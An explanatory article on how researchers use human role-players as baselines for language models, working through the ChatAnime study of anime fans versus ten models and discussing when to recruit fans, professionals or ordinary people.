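# Human Role-Players as the Baseline for Language Models: Recruiting Enthusiasts or Experts, and What the Comparison Can Show

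## What a human role-player baseline is and what it is used for

In research on language models, role-play means speaking or acting as an assigned character or in an assigned role. The model receives a description of the part and a user's message to the character, then replies as the character would. When researchers give people the same parts and messages, the people's performance or behaviour is the human baseline to which the model is compared.

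Language models play many kinds of roles. In *The Oscars of AI Theater*, an early survey, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) distinguished personas, which consist of a few broad attributes such as gender and location, from characters, which have a history, relationships and a manner of speech and often come from a novel or film. Other researchers have models play ordinary chatbot users. *State of AI* (2026), a study of traffic through the model-routing service OpenRouter, attributed more than half of all use of open-source models to role-play.

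A language model computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Software draws one token, appends it and repeats. If the text begins with a character description, the likely continuations are things that someone fitting the description might say. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compared this to improvised theatre because the model, unlike an actor with a script, does not settle on one fixed character in advance. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. If a user has the model "think of" an object, plays to the end and then regenerates the final answer, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. They note that a hidden scratchpad in which the model records its choice removes the problem. An evaluator who samples a second reply to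 the same prompt may therefore see the part played differently.

### An example without an answer key

Suppose the character described is Agnes Rendall, a 61-year-old widow who keeps a lighthouse on a northern island in 1893. She has never seen a city, speaks in short sentences and dislikes fuss. A user writes that he lost his job this morning and can't bring himself to tell his wife.

A human player who reads many sea novels answers as Agnes: "Sit. I let the lamp go out once and told nobody for two days. Worst part of it, those two days. Tell her before supper." A language model given the same description answers: "I am sorry, friend. Even the fiercest storm passes, and losing your post makes you no less a man. Choose a quiet hour tonight, tell her plainly, and let her carry some of the weight. What do you fear she will say?"

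No answer key can settle which reply is correct. The description doesn't specify what Agnes says, so dozens of replies would suit her, and two good ones may have few words in common. Some benchmarks still score role-play by counting the words a reply shares with a stored text, or by checking whether the model picks the choice a character made in the book. *TRACE Bench* (2026) acknowledges that such scores require few resources and are stable, but argues that neither word overlap nor remembering the plot amounts to faithful role-play. Helpfulness, the usual measure of an AI assistant, can also be misleading, because a more helpful model is worse at playing the user's enemy, as Chen and colleagues observed.

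A few properties of a reply have a checkable answer. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) wrote 480 scenes that each contain a fact the character could not have learned. Each scene has a twin in which only that fact differs, and the rate at which models mention the twin's fact measures lucky guessing. Eleven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, used speech their character could not understand at a rate 67 percentage points above guessing, and speech the character could not hear at 72 points above. Five of six proprietary models rarely did either. The test is sound and needs no human player, but a reply that stays within what the character knows can still be wooden.

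The rest is a matter of judgement, so evaluators use people both to judge the replies and to show how a person would play the part. A model judge, a language model that scores replies in place of a human rater, costs far less. *PersonaEval* (2025) tested a basic requirement for judging, whether models can tell from a dialogue which character is speaking, and concluded that they were not yet "human enough" to judge role-play. That conclusion may be out of date, because it concerns models from mid-2025 and the same experiments found that stronger reasoning helped. A more recent survey, *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (2026), still lists human evaluation alongside automatic scoring and finds drawbacks in both.

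Most language-model benchmarks nonetheless lack a human baseline. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmarks of every kind, counted 146 that compared models with people and 305 that did not.

### Three uses of human role-players

People can write reference responses, set a level of performance for a model to match or exceed, or provide a sample of human behaviour for it to resemble. A model can meet one of these standards and fail another.

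A reference response is a human-written answer that researchers compare with a model's answer. In *Video2Roleplay* (2025), for instance, the model judge is given the "real answer" and told to give high marks to replies close to it. If the sea-novel reader's reply were the reference, the model's reply to the jobless man would score badly for lacking a lamp and a supper, though nothing is wrong with it. Evaluators can also show the two replies side by side and ask for a preference, as *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025) did at every turn of its dialogues. The model's reply can then be preferred without sounding like the human one.

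That is the second use of a baseline, as a level of performance. Raters score the person and the model on the same scale, and the higher score wins. The model playing Agnes might well score higher on emotional support, since it offers sympathy and a plan and asks the man a question. The result then depends on which human set the level. *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) includes a small pilot of this sort on a related task, predicting which of several replies a participant in a conversation had preferred. Over seven conversations, the weakest of three human annotators was right half the time, which is chance, and the strongest was right 72 per cent of the time. The best models averaged 66.5 per cent, which is better than the weakest annotator but worse than the strongest.

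The third use is to measure how closely a model resembles people, including their curtness and clumsiness, rather than how well it performs. This suits studies in which the model stands in for people, as simulated survey respondents or as simulated users for testing other software. One version compares distributions of answers. *SimBench* (2025) scored 45 models on a scale where 100 means reproducing the spread of answers that real groups gave and 0 means doing no better than spreading the answers evenly. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Another version tests whether the model passes for a person. In *TRACER* (2026), annotators saw two dialogues with the same user profile, one of them real, and tried to pick the real one. They succeeded 61.8 per cent of the time against a model that had only copied examples in training, but 49.5 per cent of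 the time against the fully trained model, which is no better than chance.

The language model's Agnes would probably fail such a test, because her consolation is smooth, her advice is complete, and she closes with a question that chatbots often ask. Annotators in *TRACER* recognised general-purpose models by this kind of neatness, and *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) describes the replies of GPT-5 and another large model as wordy, hedged and more like an assistant's than a person's.

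In real experiments, too, the measurements give different results for the same models. In *MIMESIS* (2026), three leading commercial models scored 3.8 to 3.9 out of 5 for similarity to human writing style, higher than the paper's own trained simulator. Yet a judge separated the commercial models' conversations from human ones with an accuracy 42 to 49 points away from chance, where 50 is the maximum, and had more trouble with the trained simulator. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* compared a model trained to match what the user actually said with one trained to pass as human. The two matched the user's words about equally well, but the second was clearly more human-like.

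A model can do well on one comparison and badly on another. A model that answered "dunno mate, just tell her" might pass for a person but lose badly on both support and character. One that returned the lamp story every time would match the reference perfectly but still misrepresent people, since forty players would each tell a different story.

### Player, conversation partner and rater

People in these studies do up to three jobs. The player speaks as the character, the conversation partner talks to the character, and the rater scores or compares the responses. *PingPong* (Gusev, 2024), an automated benchmark in which models do all three jobs, at first used one model as both partner and judge. Gusev later split the two jobs, partly to save money and partly because a judge needs the full character description. Real users often lack that description, so the combined model made an unrealistic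 user. Similarly, a human partner who has read the scoring criteria can unintentionally steer the conversation towards them.

*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) shows how much care the partner's role can require. Board-certified psychiatrists played patients while a model interviewed them in writing. Each psychiatrist had a sheet giving the patient's background, manner and reasons for holding back, but not the diagnosis or the scoring key. Each of 60 scenarios ran twice, once with an ordinary model and once with a specially trained one, at least 48 hours apart, and the psychiatrist did not know which was which. Because some psychiatrists had helped check scenarios months before, the researchers had the same psychiatrist play both encounters of a pair, so that any familiarity would affect both models equally.

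Letting players rate their own work is a more obvious hazard. In *Role of Creativity in the Effectiveness of Cognitive Reappraisal*, a psychology experiment on reinterpreting upsetting material, participants rated the creativity of their own responses 5.41 on average, while experts rated the same responses 4.68. The two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.16 across 748 responses, which matters more than the inflation because subtracting a constant would correct generous scores but not a different ordering. *LLMs vs. Chinese Anime Enthusiasts* (Qiu, Pu and colleagues, 2025) used fans as both writers and raters but did not let them rate their own replies.

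Sometimes the overlap is deliberate. For *HumanLM* (2026), 111 crowd workers wrote their own response to a Reddit post and then judged how closely three models' responses resembled it, which the writer is best placed to judge. The eleven participants in *AttuneBench* talked with a model, drafted the "golden" reply they would have liked to receive, and ranked it against two replies from the model. The ranking is good evidence of what each participant wanted. Because participants knew which reply was theirs and had read both of the model's replies before writing it, the ranking would be poor evidence that people write better replies than models.

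The rater can also be the conversation partner, which changes what the scores mean. Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025), in *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, had crowd workers chat with models and rate the conversations, then gave 96 of the 314 transcripts to three outsiders each. The participants' and outsiders' ratings of how alike user and model sounded showed no clear relationship. After one chat about moving house, the participant rated the conversation 1 out of 5, while the outsiders averaged 3.67. Some of that gap is noise, since the outsiders also agreed poorly with one another. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, found that outsiders' scores for supposedly separate qualities of a transcript reflected one general impression, a halo effect. Participants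 can better judge how the conversation felt, while outsiders can compare many players' responses to the same message.

### Who the people are, and the order of decisions

An enthusiast, such as a fan or hobby player, knows a domain through devoted interest but has no professional training in the task. A professional, such as an actor, writer, counsellor or defence official, has training in the task or a close equivalent and does it for pay. An ordinary participant, like most crowd workers, has neither the devotion nor the training. The labels describe a person's relation to a particular task. For example, a psychiatrist who plays a patient has met hundreds of patients, but her profession is treating them.

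Published papers often leave out who the human participants were. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a review of how language researchers used human evaluation from 2023 to 2025, found gaps in the reporting of recruitment, guidelines and agreement between raters, even though it gave credit for any mention. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, calls for evaluators to report the human results with their uncertainty and any differences between the human and model tests. Both are easier to supply if evaluators decide what they want to learn before they recruit. If they hire stage actors and then want to know whether a model resembles ordinary islanders, they cannot fix the mismatch with statistics.

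1. Choose the use (reference, level or sample) and write down the sentence that the study should support.
2. Name the target population, the group of people about whom the study is to draw a conclusion, and decide whether enthusiasts, professionals or ordinary participants can represent it.
3. Recruit and screen the players, and watch for self-selection: people decide for themselves whether to join, and those who do differ from those who do not.
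4. Fix the format, from a single reply to a long conversation or a whole game, such as a wargame or a session of Dungeons and Dragons.
5. Set the instructions, information, limits and pay. Equal conditions means that people and models get the same information, instructions, limits and chances to revise, or that the evaluator reports where these differ.
6. Choose the raters and write the rating scale, which lists the qualities to score and describes what each score means. Decide whether anyone will do two jobs, and arrange blind rating, in which raters do not learn whether a person or a model produced a response.
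7. Plan the analysis before the ratings arrive, including how to tell a real difference from the luck of which players, raters and scenarios happened to be in the study.
8. State the result for the people, task and conditions that the study covered.

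## A worked case: forty anime fans and ten language models

In ChatAnime, Qiu and colleagues had anime fans and language models play the same characters. They released the study as a preprint in August 2025 and published a revised version in July 2026 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. The preprint is detailed enough, with its prompts and a table of costs, that a reader can follow nearly every decision in the list above and check some of the arithmetic.

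Other researchers had tested language models separately on playing fictional characters and on giving emotional support. ChatAnime tests both at once: someone tells a favourite character about an everyday problem, and the character should reply in a way that helps. Qiu and colleagues give the example of a depressed fan of the series *Naruto*. Encouragement from Naruto, who was an outcast before he became a hero, might help this fan more than the same words from a stranger. The performance of the fans who took part in the study is the baseline for the models.

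### Characters, scenarios and replies

The researchers hand-picked 20 popular characters from four online anime communities to cover a range of personalities. They include Luffy, the cheerful pirate captain of *One Piece*; Gintoki, the lazy odd-job man of *Gintama*; Taiga, the short-tempered schoolgirl of *Toradora!*; and Violet, a former soldier who writes letters for other people in *Violet Evergarden*. All come from works released before 2022, so the models' training data probably included them.

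GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, drafted the users' problems. The researchers specified four kinds of user (student, office worker, freelancer and self-employed person), four typical places for each, and nine emotions, which makes 144 combinations. GPT-4o wrote two events for each combination, and the researchers picked 60 of the 288 scenarios. In one, a student eats alone in the canteen while another research group laughs nearby. A few scenarios are happy, such as one in which a shopkeeper has just found good stock at a low price.

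Each scenario has two rounds. Every player of a character receives the same opening message, but GPT-4o writes the user's second message after reading the player's first reply, so the conversations diverge. In one scenario, the user is an office worker furious that another department has not delivered its ETL script, a program that moves data between systems. The fan who played Gintoki asked what ETL was, which suits an odd-job man in a comic version of old Edo. The office worker explained the term and asked how to settle a dispute over who was responsible. The model DeepSeek-V3 had Gintoki suggest a strawberry parfait. The office worker replied that there was no time for dessert and asked whether Gintoki never worried when someone held up a job. The fan and the model therefore answered different questions in the second round, and each player's first reply partly determined how hard the second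 would be.

The instructions told players to act as the user's good friend, draw on the character's real experiences without inventing any, and keep the conversation going, for example with a follow-up question. Replies were to contain no narration or emoji and to be 50 to 150 Chinese characters long, roughly 30 to 100 English words. The models' prompt also included a profile of the character from a fan wiki.

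### Twenty writers and forty raters

The researchers sent a questionnaire to anime groups across China and also recruited fans at an anime-themed shopping mall in Shanghai. The questionnaire covered people's history with anime, their favourite works, the characters they knew and how well they wrote. From 300 valid questionnaires, the researchers chose 20 fans to write replies and 40 to rate them, matching each to a character they knew well. The reported total is 40 fans, so the 20 writers were apparently among the raters.

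A writer earned 600 RMB for the 120 replies that one character required, two for each of the 60 scenarios. The reported total of 2,400 human replies equals 20 writers at 120 replies each, which means that one fan wrote all the replies for each character. If the fan who wrote Gintoki, for example, was tired or a clumsy writer, no other fan's replies could balance it. The ten models each played all 20 characters, producing 24,000 replies in total.

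### From ten models to five

To reduce the amount of human rating, Qiu and colleagues first used three models (GPT-4.1, Qwen-Max and Gemini 2.5 Flash) as judges to narrow the ten models to five. The judges scored the models' replies on the same scale that the fans would later use. All three judges were also among the ten models being scored. Two placed in the top five, and the third came sixth.

The judges gave the leading models similar scores. DeepSeek-V3 came first with an average of 4.85 out of 5. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 took the last place on the shortlist with 4.73, just ahead of Gemini's 4.69. When the fans rated the shortlist, Claude Sonnet 4 rose from fifth among the models to second. Because the order changed so much within the top five, a gap of 0.04 points was weak grounds for excluding a model, and one of the rejected models might have done well with the fans. The five rejected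 models included both of those that their developers had specially trained for role-play.

The judges also gave far higher scores than the fans did. For example, they gave Doubao-1.5-Pro, a ByteDance model, 4.69 for sounding like a real person, while the fans gave it 3.66.

This step also affects what the final comparison means, because the researchers chose the five models for their performance on these 60 scenarios but chose the fans from a questionnaire, before the fans had written any replies for the study. The result therefore compares the better half of the models with fans who had passed a different kind of test. Qiu and colleagues accurately describe the models as "top-performing LLMs" in their abstract, but a reader can easily miss how they were selected.

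### How the fans rated the replies

Each rater judged one character. Every scenario had six versions of the dialogue, one from each shortlisted model and one from a fan, making 360 dialogues per character. A rater scored each dialogue from 1 to 5 on nine qualities, or 3,240 scores in all, and earned 360 RMB. With two raters for each of the 20 characters, the total is 129,600 scores, which matches the number the researchers report.

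Raters judged the dialogues blind and in random order. Some models had used emoji, brackets and line breaks although the prompt forbade or discouraged them, and the researchers removed these because they might have revealed which model wrote a dialogue. This was sensible, but it also hid from the raters a failure to follow instructions. The blinding may still have been imperfect, because someone who reads 60 dialogues by the same model, all in the voice of the same character, can start to recognise its habits.

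Raters scored diversity separately, because nobody can tell from one dialogue whether a player is repetitive. They read ten replies from the same source at a time and gave each batch a score from 1 to 5. A low score meant that the replies had similar openings and little variety in language, and a high score meant that they differed clearly in structure and expression. This added 2,880 scores.

The researchers measured agreement between the two groups of raters with a weighted version of Kendall's tau. The basic statistic compares how often two raters put pairs of items in the same order with how often they put them in opposite orders. It is 1 when the orders are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. The weighted version gives more importance to items near the top of the ranking. Agreement was 0.55 for the nine qualities and 0.66 for diversity. In the basic version, with no ties,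 0.55 would mean that the raters agreed on the order of about 78 pairs in every 100. That is well above chance, but the raters still often disagreed about which of two replies was better.

### Results

The table gives the average scores. Each of the three middle columns combines three of the nine qualities, and the overall average excludes diversity. Qwen-Max is Alibaba's model and GPT-4.1 is OpenAI's.

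| Player | Overall average | Basic dialogue | Role-playing | Emotional support | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.10 | 4.22 | 3.95 | 4.13 | 2.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.97 | 4.18 | 3.72 | 4.01 | 3.01 |
| Qwen-Max | 3.97 | 4.14 | 3.70 | 4.05 | 3.18 |
| Fans | 3.95 | 4.14 | 3.79 | 3.93 | 3.90 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.91 | 4.11 | 3.62 | 3.99 | 3.57 |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | 3.82 | 4.01 | 3.51 | 3.92 | 3.49 |

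Qiu and colleagues concluded that top-performing models surpass human fans in role-playing and emotional support. The plural "models" is misleading for role-playing, because only DeepSeek-V3 beat the fans, who outscored the other four. The claim about emotional support is better supported, since four of the five models outscored the fans and Doubao-1.5-Pro scored only 0.01 lower. In the overall average, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen-Max lead the fans by only 0.02 points. The preprint reports no significance test or confidence interval for any of these differences, so it gives no grounds for treating such a small lead as real.

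The scores for the separate qualities show more clearly where the models did better.

| Quality | What the raters judged | Fans | DeepSeek-V3 | Models above the fans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the reply answer the user's message? | 4.31 | 4.41 | 5 of 5 |
| Fluency | Does it sound like a real person? | 4.05 | 4.05 | 0 of 5 |
| Coherence | Does the conversation hold together across both rounds? | 4.06 | 4.20 | 4 of 5 |
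| Character knowledge | Does it use correct facts about the character? | 3.81 | 3.93 | 1 of 5 |
| Speech style | Does it match the character's way of speaking? | 3.75 | 3.94 | 1 of 5 |
| Behavioural habits | Does it fit the character's personality and values? | 3.82 | 3.99 | 1 of 5 |
| Emotional value | Does the user get understanding and encouragement? | 4.05 | 4.18 | 4 of 5 |
| Experience sharing | Does the character offer a fitting experience of their own? | 3.68 | 3.96 | 2 of 5 |
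| Demand matching | Does the reply meet the user's need for comfort or advice? | 4.05 | 4.26 | 5 of 5 |

All five models beat the fans on consistency and demand matching. These qualities come closest to what developers train any assistant to do, which is to answer the question and give users what they need. Only DeepSeek-V3 beat the fans on the three qualities that concern the character. Most of these models, then, were more helpful than the fans but somewhat worse at playing Gintoki or Taiga.

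The researchers' example is consistent with this. The fan, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4 all captured Luffy's optimism in their replies to the lonely student in the canteen. The two models also gave concrete advice and asked questions to help the student find a way forward, while the fan mostly offered encouragement. DeepSeek-V3 mentioned Luffy's ship, crew and past, and the fan gave fewer such details. DeepSeek-V3 had its largest lead, 0.28 points, in experience sharing, where a reply that doesn't include an experience can get no more than a middling score.

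Fluency is the only quality on which no model beat the fans, though DeepSeek-V3 equalled their score of 4.05. That score is surprisingly modest for people on a question about whether they sound human.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that the models did well on emotional value because they can offer support tirelessly, while people's moods vary. This is plausible for someone who has to write 120 comforting messages. If it's right, a tired writer's later replies should score worse than the earlier ones, but the researchers don't report that comparison.

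### Diversity and the overall ranking

The fans beat the models most clearly on diversity, scoring 3.90 against 3.57 for the best model, GPT-4.1, and 2.93 for DeepSeek-V3, which was the best model on the other measures combined. In one printed set of eight replies as Taiga, DeepSeek-V3 began all eight with the Chinese equivalent of "Hmph", and Qwen-Max began seven that way. The fan used a similar opening twice and otherwise started with a complaint about pop quizzes, a warning not to take her picture, or a question about what a research group was. The researchers selected these examples, which therefore illustrate the scores but add little evidence.

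A user who talks to Taiga once would find "Hmph" perfectly in character, but a user who talks to her every evening would hear it repeatedly. Scoring dialogues one at a time measures the first experience, while the study's purpose is companionship, which is closer to the second.

This is why it matters that the overall average leaves out diversity. Qiu and colleagues describe it in one passage as a fourth dimension alongside basic dialogue, role-playing and emotional support. If the four dimensions have equal weight, the fans come first with 3.94, and no model scores above 3.83. If diversity is instead added as a tenth, equally weighted quality, DeepSeek-V3 stays ahead of the fans, by 3.99 to 3.95. Neither formula is the correct one, particularly since scoring a batch of ten replies is different from scoring one dialogue. But the overall ranking of people and models depends on a choice of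 weights that can't be derived from the data.

The researchers also suggest that current models may face a trade-off between diversity and the other abilities. Among the five models, the two that scored lowest overall were the most diverse, but five models are too few to establish a general pattern. The fans had the highest diversity and the second-best role-playing, which shows that the task itself does not force this trade-off.

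### Two figures that do not fit

Most of the study's totals agree with its description, but two do not. The first is the writers' pay. Twenty writers at 600 RMB each should have cost 12,000 RMB, but the cost table lists 24,000 RMB for responses. That is the right amount for 40 writers, but 40 writers would have produced 4,800 replies, and the dataset has 2,400.

The preprint does not explain the difference, and its wording allows more than one explanation. The abstract describes dialogue from "these 40 Chinese anime enthusiasts", while the main text refers to 20 writers and, at one point, to selecting 20 fans' responses. Possibly 40 people wrote and the researchers kept half of the work. The human scores would then come from a selected set, and the baseline would be stronger than the description of the 20 writers suggests. It is equally possible that the writers received 600 RMB per round,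 or that the table contains a mistake.

The second exception is in the description of the participants. According to the preprint, 91.85 per cent had a bachelor's degree or higher. No number of graduates among 40 people gives that figure, since 36 would be 90 per cent and 37 would be 92.5 per cent. The other reported shares, 94.57 per cent aged 18 to 30 and 83.15 per cent students, are also impossible for 40 people. All three fit a group of 184, with 169 graduates, 174 people aged 18 to 30 and 153 students. The reported ratio of 1.27 men to every woman also fits that group if it had 103 men and 81 women. No other group size up to 300, the number of valid questionnaires, fits all three percentages.

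The percentages therefore probably describe a larger set of candidates, although the preprint presents them as a profile of the participants and never mentions 184 people. This doesn't affect the scores, but it leaves the age, education and occupation of the 20 people who supplied the human baseline unknown.

Both discrepancies remain unexplained. The abstract of the ACL version repeats the figures of 40 fans and 2,400 human replies but addresses neither. Qiu and colleagues have made the dataset public, and if its files identify the writers, counting them would resolve the first discrepancy. To resolve the second, the researchers would have to say which group they were describing.

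### The revised version and the age of the models

The preprint was titled *LLMs vs. Chinese Anime Enthusiasts*, which framed the study as a contest. *ChatAnime*, the ACL version (Qiu, Pu and colleagues, 2026), dropped that framing from the title and put "User-Centered Emotional Support" in the subtitle. The main finding is almost the same, but the sentence reporting it in the abstract now begins "Experimental results under our evaluation setting show", and "human fans" has become "anime fans".

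These changes are small improvements. The new phrase limits the result to these raters, this scale and these two-round conversations, and readers are less likely to mistake "anime fans" for people in general. But the qualification is vague, and a reader of the abstract can't tell from it that one model accounts for the result on role-playing.

The abstracts also present the fans differently. The preprint's abstract refers to a "rigorous nationwide selection process" and to fans with "profound knowledge" of their characters, as if they were experts. The ACL abstract drops this language and presents anime enthusiasts as typical users of character platforms, with the work stress and loneliness that the scenarios describe. These are different reasons for choosing fans. The study used them both to show how well someone can play a part, which calls for an expert, and to judge whether a reply would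 be welcome, which a typical user is better placed to do.

All the models in the comparison have since been superseded. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page, the company announced the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4 in April 2026 and recommended Claude Sonnet 5.5 as its replacement. Anthropic withdrew the older model on June 15, weeks before the ACL version appeared. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V4 on April 24, 2026, and pointed an existing general-purpose model name in its API, "deepseek-chat", to the new generation until that name expired in July. A researcher who reran an unchanged script under that name during those months would have tested a different model. OpenAI, Alibaba and ByteDance also have newer models. The scores record how 2025 models compared with these fans, and both the fans' lead in diversity and the models' lead in emotional support need to be tested again.

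## Choosing between enthusiasts, professionals and ordinary people

Qiu and colleagues treated the fans they recruited both as skilled performers and as typical users of character chatbots. Evaluators can avoid this double role by writing down the claim they intend to make before they recruit anyone, because the claim determines the target population. "Better than a fellow fan", "better than a counsellor" and "better than most adults" concern different people, and a sample that supports one claim may be useless for another.

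### Three claims and the people they require

Suppose a company wants to claim that its Gintoki comforts users better than a fellow fan would. The target population is then the fans a user might meet, for example in a group chat, with their usual range of knowledge and writing ability. The ChatAnime writers had passed a selection process, so they probably played the part better than those fans would. A model that beats the writers therefore probably beats ordinary fans too, but losing to them wouldn't settle the company's claim, because the model might still beat ordinary fans.

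An evaluator who wants to claim that a model is "better than a trained performer or counsellor" has to choose between the two. An improvising actor and a counsellor would write Gintoki's reply to an unhappy office worker quite differently, so beating one is no evidence that the model would beat the other. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* requires evaluators who use an "expert" baseline to state the experts' specific domain and their education or professional experience, because readers can't otherwise interpret the comparison. It also warns that small samples give noisy baselines, which matters here because the trained groups in well-known comparisons have consisted of five crisis-line volunteers, eight political consultants, 13 therapists and 19 canvassers.

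A claim that a model is better than most adults should be tested against a broad sample of ordinary people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), proposes such a baseline for ten mental faculties, including social cognition, which includes responding appropriately in social situations. Burnell and colleagues recommend a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school degree. A wide sample captures the range of human ability. They set an educational minimum because many real situations require knowledge that people develop fully only in adulthood and usually sharpen through schooling. They illustrate the method with hypothetical systems and have not yet measured the baseline.

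The method measures each system by the percentage of people it outperforms. This fits the word "most" better than a comparison with the average. Suppose ten people play Agnes, the lighthouse keeper. Nine of them score 4 out of 5 and the tenth scores 1, for an average of 3.7. A model that scores 3.8 beats the average but outperforms only one of the ten people.

The educational minimum narrows the claim from "most adults" to "most adults who finished secondary school", a much smaller group in some countries. Most adults have also never seen *Gintama*, so beating them at playing Gintoki would mean little. An invented character like Agnes suits a representative sample much better, because anyone can read her description in a minute.

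### What each group can do

Fans know the canon (the events and facts of the official work) and how the characters talk. A fan of *Toradora!* can tell that Taiga would probably scold a friend before helping him, and can imagine how she would say it. Professionals are skilled and used to working under constraints. An improviser can take on a part at a minute's notice, a staff writer can keep to a word limit, and a counsellor can answer someone in distress without knowing what that person will say next. But they may not know who Taiga is. Ordinary people show what is typical, so they are the right choice when a study measures a model's resemblance to people rather than its skill.

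Some useful groups fall between these categories. *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training* (2026) used social-work students. In 64 text conversations, one student counselled another, who played a client from a case study. In another 74, students counselled a language model that played clients from the same case studies. Trainees would otherwise practise with the students who played clients, who were neither actors nor real clients. This makes those students a good baseline for judging whether a model can replace a classmate, but a poor one for judging whether it behaves like a real client.

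Knowing a character, writing well and comforting someone are separate skills. A fan who remembers every episode of *Gintama* may still write stiff dialogue, and being good at consoling friends doesn't enable someone to sound like Gintoki. Qiu and colleagues do not describe testing whether their fans could comfort people, which may partly explain why the fans did worse against the models on emotional support than on role-playing.

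### Reputation and tested performance

Years of interest and standing among peers don't predict performance well, though evaluators can easily ask about them. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested this at six workshops with 123 specialists in medicine, ecology, biosecurity and related fields. The specialists rated how well they and their colleagues would do on factual questions about their subject, then answered the questions. Their self-ratings agreed closely with their colleagues' ratings of them (correlations between 0.68 and 0.94), and specialists with more years of experience tended to be rated higher. At two workshops most participants were strangers, and they based their ratings of each other on introductions of about a minute.

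The ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. Across the six workshops, the correlation between an expert's status and the size of their errors after a group discussion ranged from −0.47 to 0.12. Five of the six correlations were negative, meaning that higher-status experts tended to be more accurate. None was statistically significant, but each workshop had only 13 to 25 people, so a modest relationship could easily have been missed. Status probably predicts accuracy to some extent, but much less than the experts believed.

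Later research on expert estimates supports the same conclusion. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, participants judged whether published findings would hold up in a repeat study. The study detected no link between their accuracy and their education, publications, training or experience, but accuracy did correlate moderately with scores on a numeracy test. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* found no clear difference in performance by age, title or employer among 76 participants who answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef. The one exception was that participants who had published judged their own uncertainty better than those who had not.

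Persuasion is closer to playing a character than estimating facts is, since it also involves writing to another person in real time. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people and AI systems try to change strangers' views on British policy issues. The strangers rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a typed conversation, and the researchers compared the change with that after a neutral chat. Before the main experiment, 1,154 crowd workers competed in a four-round tournament on the same task. The researchers invited roughly the top tenth to continue, and 87 took part.

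These 87 later shifted views by 7.2 points, compared with 4.7 for crowd workers who had not gone through the tournament. Professional canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, shifted views by 6.9 points. Three weeks of testing had identified amateurs who were about as persuasive as experienced professionals. The comparison somewhat favours the amateurs, who had held about 13 practice conversations in this format, while the canvassers had held none. Even so, it is good evidence that an evaluator can learn more from people's performance on the task itself than from their careers in a similar one.

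Burgman and colleagues offer a reason why experience alone may not be enough. It improves judgement when feedback is quick and unambiguous, as it is for weather forecasters, who see the next day whether it rained. A fan may have watched *Gintama* for ten years without ever getting feedback on how well they play Gintoki.

### The case for enthusiasts, and the case against

Qiu and colleagues point out that fans are the likely users of an anime chatbot. Using a product doesn't qualify someone to compete with it, so this is a weak reason to choose fans as the baseline for a claim about skill. The choice makes more sense if the claim is about what users gain, because the evaluator then needs to measure the ability of the people those users could otherwise turn to.

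A fan is the alternative to the model only for some users, such as those who would otherwise post in an anime group. Others would call a sister or tell nobody. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly argue that the benefits of AI persuasion depend on what it displaces, and they caution that AI's lead over strangers may not extend to people the audience already knows and trusts. Trust probably matters at least as much in comforting someone. A study like ChatAnime can therefore support a claim about fans who are strangers to the user, but not about friends who are fans.

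There may also be no professional whose job matches the task of writing comforting replies as Gintoki. His voice actor knows how he speaks, the series' writers know the character, and a counsellor knows how to comfort people, but each covers only part of the task. An evaluator could have a writer and a counsellor work together on each reply. This would probably produce excellent reference responses, but users could not find replies of that standard outside the study. The lack of a matching profession is a good reason to use fans, but it does not justify calling them experts.

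The main argument against fans is that they may be a weak baseline, so a model could beat them and still be mediocre. How weak depends on how the evaluator chooses them. The most persuasive people in Hackenburg and colleagues' study were competitive debaters, who resemble hobby players more than salaried professionals, and they were formidable because they had proved themselves in tournaments. Fans who had proved themselves in blind auditions would also be a demanding baseline.

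Devoted fans may also turn a character into a caricature by exaggerating their community's favourite jokes and traits. Users from the same community may enjoy this, so it does little to weaken a claim about user satisfaction. To test faithfulness to the original work, an evaluator would do better to compare both fans and models with the work itself or with its writers.

### Crisis volunteers, therapists and political consultants

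Several studies have compared language models with people who have relevant training. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) compared GPT-4 with a lay group and a trained group. GPT-4 and both groups replied in writing to the same ten first-person accounts, five of good experiences and five of bad ones. The lay group was the five most compassionate writers from a pool of ten crowd workers, chosen with help from seven graduate students and research assistants. The trained group was five volunteers from a Toronto crisis line, who are not strictly professionals because they are unpaid. Across four experiments, 556 raters read pairs of replies, one from a person and one from GPT-4, and scored each for compassion.

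| Human group | Did raters know the author? | GPT-4's score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected laypeople | No | 4.08 | 3.50 |
| Selected laypeople | Half did | 4.06 | 3.60 |
| Crisis volunteers | About half did | 4.08 | 3.47 |
| Crisis volunteers | Yes | 3.91 | 3.41 |

GPT-4's lead over trained volunteers was about the same as its lead over laypeople. In a direct comparison of the two human groups, raters found the laypeople no less compassionate and preferred neither group.

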